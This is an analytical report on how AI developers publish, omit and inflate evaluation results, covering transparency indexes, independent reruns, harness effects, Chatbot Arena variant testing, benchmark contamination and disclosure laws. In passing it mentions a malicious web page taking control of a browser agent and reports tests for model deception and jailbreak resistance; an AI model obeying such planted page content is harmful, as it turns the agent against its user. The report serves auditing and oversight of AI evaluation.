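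The four companies with risk results were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google isn't among them, although it published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with chemical and biological test results. The indicator requires a company to publish risk results at the same time as the model, so Google may have been left out because it published its results later.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that developers became more secretive about their tests. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, and the researchers had made some of the older ones stricter. Only seven companies reported on themselves, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for information on the other six. Most of the indicators also concern subjects other than testing, such as training data, energy use and terms of service. Developers did withhold some information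 they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that frontier labs are disclosing less. Its chapter on the subject, *Responsible AI* (2026), cites the same fall from 58 to 40, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The chapter also makes its own comparison of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all developers reported results on common capability tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench Verified. Most results were missing for nine public benchmarks of safety, bias and factual accuracy. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had one on the jailbreak test StrongREJECT. Stanford HAI notes that developers test for safety internally but rarely publish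 benchmark results that outsiders can compare.

A survey's results depend heavily on what it counts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight developers' reports and counted any test in a risk area, including private ones.

| Developer and model | Biological or chemical weapons | Hacking | Automating AI research | Deception and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
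| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, without details | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

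By this count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tests in every area. The models differ slightly from those in the Stanford comparison, but the results contrast mainly because these developers rely heavily on their own tests or on private ones from contractors. An outsider can see that Anthropic and OpenAI both tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, but can't easily use the results to tell which model is more dangerous. For the three Chinese models in the last row, an outsider can't even tell whether such tests took place.

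### Details missing from the fullest reports

A published result can be hard to interpret if the report leaves out how the developer obtained it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examines three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, which cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked the reporting of each chemical or biological benchmark against a standard called STREAM and invited the companies to dispute their judgements.

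Eight of the standard's 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and the remaining seven were not met by any. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the tester elicited the model's performance, or a clear statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reports usually met far fewer criteria for any single test. The Gemini report fully or partly met at most five of the 19 criteria that applied to a test.

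All three reports also included a version of the VCT, the virology test, but they left out different details. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, so readers couldn't tell whether its model had beaten them. OpenAI and Anthropic included expert scores without confidence intervals, which left readers unable to tell how much of the models' lead might be due to chance.

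The o3 report shows that a small choice of method can change how two models compare. OpenAI used a version of the VCT in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used but didn't explain that the easier format might hide a difference between the models, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems.

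Private tests give readers even less information. Anthropic reported results on 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example, so a reader can't judge whether the questions require planning or only the recall of facts. Scores are also hard to compare with so few questions, since a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 8 points.

Because the researchers picked reports that were already unusually detailed, their results are weak evidence about the typical developer, which probably discloses less. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. That impression is consistent with the falling transparency score, since a company can describe its biology tests more fully while revealing less about its training data.

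*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a rigorous evaluation when it shows only that they filled in the form.

### Social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covered many more models but different subjects. They read 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 a result with enough detail to understand it.

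Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for third-party evaluations. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers found the third-party sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects. A developer's report was included because a model came out, and it scores zero on every subject it omits. If 30% of developers' entries scored 2.4 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.72. Much of the gap could therefore come from how often developers report on a subject rather than how well they do it.

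Changes within one company are easier to interpret. Meta's OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 got the top score for reporting on bias. Llama 3 scored 1, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 scored 0, and Llama 4 scored 1. Meta knew how to run and describe such tests, so a lack of suitable methods is an unlikely reason for the drop. Auditors still can't tell from the scores whether Meta stopped testing or only stopped publishing.

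Third parties can't supply some of the information that developers leave out, because only the developer knows what it paid its data workers or how much energy a training run took. Developers covered data and moderation labour in about 12% of their reports, and third parties did almost no work on it.

### Agents built on tested models

Many people now use AI through agents, products that combine a model with tools, memory and instructions to carry out tasks. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents and draws on public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and no information from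 third-party testing was available for 23.

The researchers found public information for 85% of the 1,350 items they looked for. The gaps were mostly about safety and how agents interact with other systems. Among the safety items, 43% were missing for chat agents, 63% for business agents and 64% for agents that operate a web browser.

Most of the agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which have their own system cards. So someone may have tested the underlying model even if the agent has no card. But Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that important behaviour comes from the tools, memory and planning that the developer adds. A test of the model alone may not show, for example, whether a malicious web page can take control of a browser agent.

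### System cards from autumn 2026

None of these counts includes the major releases of autumn 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an interactive site, lets readers compare disclosures for some models released in 2026, including Claude Mythos 5.1. The leading developers' system cards suggest that they still report on a wide range of risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, and each section separates the tests used to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold from "additional informational assessments". This helps outsiders because omitting a threshold test matters more than omitting an informational one.

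Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes some unflattering results. In tests without the product's additional safeguards, the model refused malicious requests in agent settings less often than any other model Anthropic compared. It also did worse than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The card says the model matched or beat two earlier ones on "all cyber evaluations we report", which leaves open whether Anthropic ran others that it didn't report. That wording is natural for a summary and isn't a sign of concealment.

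A survey that reads one document per model can also count a result as missing when it appears in another document. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the safety approach as largely the same as in two earlier cards. In October 2026, OpenAI published a separate update for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, which reports its own tests of jailbreaks, health advice and deception.

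The cards' length is another difficulty. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) tries to skip anything that looks as expected. A reader who does the same could easily overlook that a routine test no longer appears.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more open about some gaps. The public version explains the scope of its redactions and its coverage of unreleased models. When a redaction is marked, readers can at least see that the developer has withheld something.

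### Why results are missing

The surveys are strong evidence that reporting is patchy and hard to compare, but much weaker evidence that developers are deliberately hiding information, because an unexplained gap could have other causes. Developers have explained a few of the gaps.

Google DeepMind ran five tests from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out two that involved internet access, citing security. The concern was about running the tests, so there was probably no result to publish. Anthropic and Google have also cited security as a reason for withholding other information from the transparency index. Yet both disclosed how they protect their models from theft, so security concerns evidently don't rule out a useful general description, even of a subject on which secrecy might seem especially important.

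The researchers who compared the three reports could only guess why developers withhold details of their chemical and biological tests. They suggest that developers may keep questions private to stop them from leaking into training data, and elicitation methods private because they are commercially valuable. Publishing a single sample question, with any dangerous details removed, would carry little risk of leaking the test into training data or revealing the elicitation methods.

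Saturation is a simpler reason for dropping a benchmark, and Anthropic gave it when it dropped GPQA Diamond. Outsiders can partly check this explanation by looking at whether earlier scores were already close to the maximum.

In anonymous interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with developers in September 2025, one person at a for-profit company said that designing new evaluation methods was extremely time-consuming, and someone at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of researchers. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the index's three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

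The interviews also give the most direct evidence on whether developers have results they don't report. One interviewee at a for-profit company said that developers often run social-impact tests only when these help sell the product, affect business measures or are required by law. Where that is so, a gap usually means that no test was run. But the same person said that the company did consider bias "to a reasonable extent" and played it down because of the political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. These are a few anonymous accounts about social impacts, and they can't show how often developers withhold results on hacking or biological weapons.

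## Independent reruns and experiments on gaming

A published score may be wrong or inflated, and anyone who can query the model can check it by running the test again. Epoch AI did this on GPQA Diamond for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
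| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the largest was one standard error. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and keeping the most common answer.

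The test could easily miss slight inflation. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a published score must be off by 5.3 points for the difference to be significant. If a developer had inflated its score by three points, the test would detect it about one time in five. The real chance is probably lower, because most of the standard error comes from the limited number of questions, and both runs used the same 198. The observed gap would therefore stay close to three points and rarely reach 5.3.

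Across the eight comparisons, the published scores were on average 0.7 points higher than the rerun scores, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 2.5 if the errors are independent. That is good evidence against large, widespread inflation on this test, but it doesn't rule out individual cases, since the comparison includes only one model per developer. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, plus or minus three points.

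A larger comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a bigger average gap. This project from a research fellowship programme matched 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The project used language models to match entries across three databases, and only 15 benchmarks had enough data. SPAR's *How We Built This* also presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. Even if the larger figure is right, developers aren't necessarily dishonest, because they know which settings suit their models and an independent tester may not.

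### How much the harness matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules as it plays. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard harness and 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

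ARC Prize's report on the previous model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains how the two harnesses differ. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. At its "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

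OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the harness used two settings that OpenAI also uses in its own products. The company argues that a test should match the way people use the model. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a shared harness is the only way to compare developers on equal terms, and it now publishes both results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening. A reader who compared that number with a rival's standard score would credit the model with as much as 37 points that came from the harness.

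ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The service through which a tester reaches the model can also affect the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that results on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Some companies that host open-weight models cut replies short or return errors, which a careless tester would count as wrong answers.

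Most of these faults lower a score, so an independent result below the developer's is weak evidence that the developer's score is inflated. Some faults raise the score instead. For example, an agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers online, and a tester who doesn't notice will overrate the model.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using ten models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found 15 recurring problems. In the worst cases, the benchmark software barely tested the model. One benchmark's code stopped every reply at the first line break, which cut off the open-weight model Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

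Changing the rule for extracting answers from replies moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. Small shifts can still change rankings, and under a common harness nine of the ten models moved by three or more places on at least one benchmark. The study doesn't present its harness as the only correct one. An outsider would probably question a score that was 86 points too low but accept one that was five points too low.

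### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

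*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site without publishing their scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 pairings and prompted the anonymous models for their identities. The replies attributed 27 variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. These counts depend on the replies being correct. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so the study can't show how much Meta gained.

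Singh and colleagues entered their own models to see how much several attempts could help. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069. The gap is well within chance, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, yet four other models ranked between the copies. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their uncertainty intervals also overlap, but if these are 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors and probably reflects some real difference.

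The paper's simulation of more attempts is harder to interpret because it reports two figures for the gain. The summary box gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. The appendix supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the variants' true strengths also vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the appendix's examples, its formula gives a gain of about 51 points for the best of 20. That formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact formula gives 39 points. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and nothing in the paper suggests that real variants differ that much.

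LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 attempts and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. It adds that a larger gain can come only from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. If all 50 variants are equally good, the winner's lead is all luck, and the exact formula gives 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner leads the average variant by about 47 points, but only about four are luck. The rest is a real advantage in winning votes on Chatbot Arena, and LMArena is right that new votes won't remove it. But the variant that voters prefer may be no better than the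 others at anything else, and a rival that entered only one variant couldn't choose among several.

LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Its initial response disappointed the software developer Simon Willison because it skipped the point he found most interesting, that developers could enter dozens of models and publish only the highest score.

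That May, LMArena (2025) changed its policy to state explicitly that all developers may test multiple variants. If a developer has tested more than ten in parallel, the released model's score stays "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard and a list of retired models. It did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently. New votes correct for luck, but without the other scores an outsider still can't tell how many variants the developer tried or how much they differed.

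Llama 4 Maverick shows a simpler way for a true score to mislead. Meta announced the model in April 2025 with a very high Chatbot Arena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released was different, and ranked far lower once voters had compared it with other models. Meta did call the tested version experimental in its announcement, but many readers took the score to describe the model they could download. Epoch AI's rerun of Maverick on GPQA Diamond came within three points of Meta's figure, so a reader who checked only that test would have had no reason to doubt the announcement.

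### Training for the test

A rerun can confirm a model's score but can't show how the model achieved it. If the training data included the test questions, the model will do just as well when an independent tester reruns the test. A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using the actual questions. This over-optimisation raises the score more than it improves the skill the test is meant to measure.

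Singh and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained one of Cohere's small models three times, changing only how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
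| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objects that an AI judge graded these answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate almost perfectly with Chatbot Arena's, but that correlation was measured on ordinary models and might not hold for one trained on this kind of data. The experiment is evidence that a developer can raise one score without improving another, but it is weaker evidence of how much a model would gain on Chatbot Arena.

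Developers can get such data from the site because it sends users' questions to their models. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs from well-known public software projects. The original fixes are also public, so they may be in a model's training data. OpenAI, which created this version of the test, stopped using it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test was limiting further gains.

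OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited (about 82 tasks) had faulty checks that reject working solutions. OpenAI later described the benchmark's problems as a combination of bad design and contamination.

These two problems push scores in opposite directions. Faulty checks lower an honest model's score by rejecting correct fixes that differ from the original programmers' fixes. A model that has memorised the original fix will pass. If a model solved all 418 of the other tasks and none of the 82, it would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% means that it passed at least 51 of the 82, though it may have worked out what the checks required rather than memorised the fixes. The published score is therefore a warning of possible memorisation, but only to someone who knows about OpenAI's audit.

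OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It then audited that test too and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Faulty tasks are also common in other benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major flaw in 25.7% of the tasks overall, 13.2% of those in mathematics and 42.2% of those in safety.

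The agent makes mistakes, so the true shares may be lower. On three benchmarks for which people had compiled lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of its findings clearly matched a listed fault, although the lists may be incomplete. Removing the tasks it flagged raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models.

### Public tests and private ones

A private test is a better check for contamination because its questions are much less likely to be in the training data. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used two such tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model has open weights, so CAISI could run it on its own machines and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set of benchmarks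 it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's results.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% |
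| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Not public | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (programming) | Not public | 44% | 60% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 16 or 17 points behind on both private tests but within five points on four of the five public ones. Contamination would produce that pattern. But the model also trailed by 14 points on the fifth public test, which covers hacking, and two of the tests on which it kept up are so close to saturation that they could hardly show a gap. The model may be weaker at hacking, abstract puzzles and the kind of programming that PortBench covers. If so, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks could explain the difference between the two-month and eight-month lags without any contamination. CAISI fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them to make the model look bad, although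 a different set might have given a different lag.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a similar result for another Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI reproduced the model's scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026, but on PortBench it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, so this public test already cast doubt on Z.ai's claim.

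The same results show that public and private tests can rank closed models differently. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified by 87.1% to 81.0%, but GPT-5.5 won on PortBench by 78.0% to 60.7%. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The models may have different strengths, since PortBench involves rewriting a program in another language rather than fixing a bug. Or Opus 4.8 may have benefited more from having seen the public tasks. Scores on new bug-fixing tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

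### What scores alone can reveal

Most outsiders can't run a private test, but they can compare each of a model's published scores with what its other scores predict. A score far above the prediction may mean that the developer tuned the model to that test or that the questions leaked.

BenchPress, the score-prediction method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, is too imprecise to catch anything but large distortions. Its 90% intervals are about 27 points wide. Suppose an auditor flags every score more than 13.5 points above its prediction. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, this rule flags 5% of uninflated scores and only about a third of those inflated by ten points. If one score in 20 is inflated by that much, about three quarters of the flags will be false alarms.

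An auditor can learn more by comparing developers' claims with independent results. LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* does this for 49 models, using verified benchmarks and users' votes as the independent evidence, and finds a correlation of 0.79 between the two. The claims for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 exceed the independent evidence by the most. That ranking alone doesn't show that its developer did anything wrong, because the largest of 49 gaps would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average even if the gaps were pure chance.

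Real specialisation, such as Claude's in software engineering, also produces scores above the prediction. An auditor who looked only at the scores might confuse the two. A new test of the same skill would help distinguish specialisation from gaming, because a model that is really specialised should do well on it too.

A developer that tuned its model to every public test would be harder still to catch. If tuning raised all of the model's scores by ten points, the method's predictions would rise to match, as they would for a model that was more able in general, and no score would stand out. If tuning raised only half of the scores, the predictions would rise by about five points. The tuned scores would then be about five points above the predictions, well within the normal error, and the untuned scores about five points below. An auditor who noticed the pattern might conclude that the model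 was weak in the areas its developer had not tuned.

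## Disclosure rules and what each would let outsiders infer

An auditor who misreads a release table usually lacks a few facts that the developer already has, such as how many tests the developer ran and which version of the model produced each score. A law could require developers to publish those facts. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require plans for handling catastrophic risks and summaries of risk assessments instead. Where the rules cover detailed test results, developers send them to officials, not the public.

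### What current laws require

| Rules | What the public gets | What only authorities get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the developer's safety framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full Model Report and reports of serious incidents | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has had power to enforce since August 2, 2026 |
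| California's SB 53 | A risk framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A risk framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports | In force from January 1, 2027; registration is open |

The EU rules require the most disclosure of test results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, requires developers that sign up to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report contains all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks. For each test, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and how the results compare with human performance and across versions. It also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office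 can ask for more. Only national security law permits redactions.

The AI Office therefore sees most of what a score-only auditor lacks, although developers don't have to report how many variants they tried and discarded. A developer acting in good faith can also deliver the report up to 15 business days after release if it first explains why it considers the risks acceptable.

The public version needs only high-level descriptions of the results, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. A "similarly safe or safer" model needs neither a public version nor an independent external evaluation. To qualify, the model must score no higher than an eligible older model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that materially raises the risk. Low scores can therefore help a developer avoid some scrutiny,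 so officials can't assume that it tried to get the highest scores it could.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts at release, including the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish this information in a system card. The law doesn't require any particular test, a list of tests or a description of the harness, so a few general paragraphs might be enough to comply.

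Two other provisions of SB 53 are more useful to someone reading scores. One bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This supports the disclosure models' premise that a seller may stay silent but cannot lie. The other requires developers to describe the kind of information they redact and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that a result was redacted, but not that the developer never included it in the report.

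New York's law closely follows California's. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to make rules (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)), which may let it require more detail than the statute does.

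Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three stronger proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories promised outside testing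 "where appropriate" but set no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported.

### Three reporting standards

Researchers have proposed more detailed standards for reporting tests, which a regulator could adopt.

| Standard | What it describes | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A chemical or biological benchmark in a model report | 23 criteria, including a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and which results would have changed the developer's conclusion |
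| Audit Cards | An evaluation and the people who carried it out | The auditors' expertise and background; the scope; the method; their access and resources; how the developer chose and paid them; independent review and corrections |
| Evaluation Cards | Results from many sources in one format | The test's design; plans and checks before the run; logs and settings; later access and maintenance; publication and replication |

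*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also asks auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. One field records when a finding expires, for example after substantial further training of the model. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Without those last two details, a reader can't judge how much it means when an auditor finds nothing wrong. An auditor given a week with a heavily safeguarded product might have missed a problem that they would have found in a month with the unprotected model.

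*Evaluation Cards* instead assembles its records automatically from public sources. It replaces a bare benchmark name with a full path, so a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" becomes an accuracy score on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of its results lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. About 98% of model and benchmark pairs have a result from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Disputed scores may attract more reruns, so disagreement could be less common among results that nobody has checked.

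A record built from published material can't reveal a test that nobody published. *Evaluation Cards* leaves pre-run plans and pilot runs to separate registers. To learn about withheld results, outsiders would still need a rule that makes developers list them.

### Matching rules to inferences

Each of the following rules would supply a fact that changes what an outsider can conclude.

| The developer must publish | What an outsider could then infer | What would remain unknown |
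|---|---|---|
| Every test it ran | Whether a missing score is a withheld one | The results of tests it chose not to run |
| The number of variants and runs, with their scores | How much of the best score is luck | Whether the winning variant is better at anything else |
| Scores on a common set of tests | Which models do better on the same tasks | Skills outside the set |
| The harness and the computation used | Whether a rerun gives the same score | How much more effort would raise it |
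| Results for each question | The error in a comparison, and signs of contamination | Whether the test measures the right skill |
| Scores with and without safeguards | What the model can do, and how much help an ordinary user gets | How the safeguards would hold up against a new attack |
| An exact version identifier | Whether the tested model is the one on sale | Whether that version behaves differently outside the test |

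A list of tests works best if the developer files it before running them. A developer who writes the list afterwards can call a disappointing run a pilot and leave it out. An entry filed in advance would name the test, the model version and the planned number of runs, and the developer would later add the result or explain why there isn't one. Readers would then know whether the developer had run the test, which would remove the uncertainty that lets bad results stay hidden in Dye's model.

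For best-of-N selection, the number of variants is useful but their individual scores are better, because a reader can use them to separate luck from real differences. Let V be the variance of the variants' scores and E the part of it that sampling error would produce. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the winner's expected true lead over the average variant is

observed lead × (V − E) / V.

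An observed lead of 4.4 points shrinks to 2.2 if sampling error makes up half the variance, and to 0.9 if it makes up four fifths. A reader who knew only that there were ten variants couldn't tell these cases apart.

Harness details include which tasks the tester used. OpenAI reported some of its SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic has usually reported on all 500. A score of 80% on the smaller set could be anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks the model would have solved. That range is wider than many gaps between leading models.

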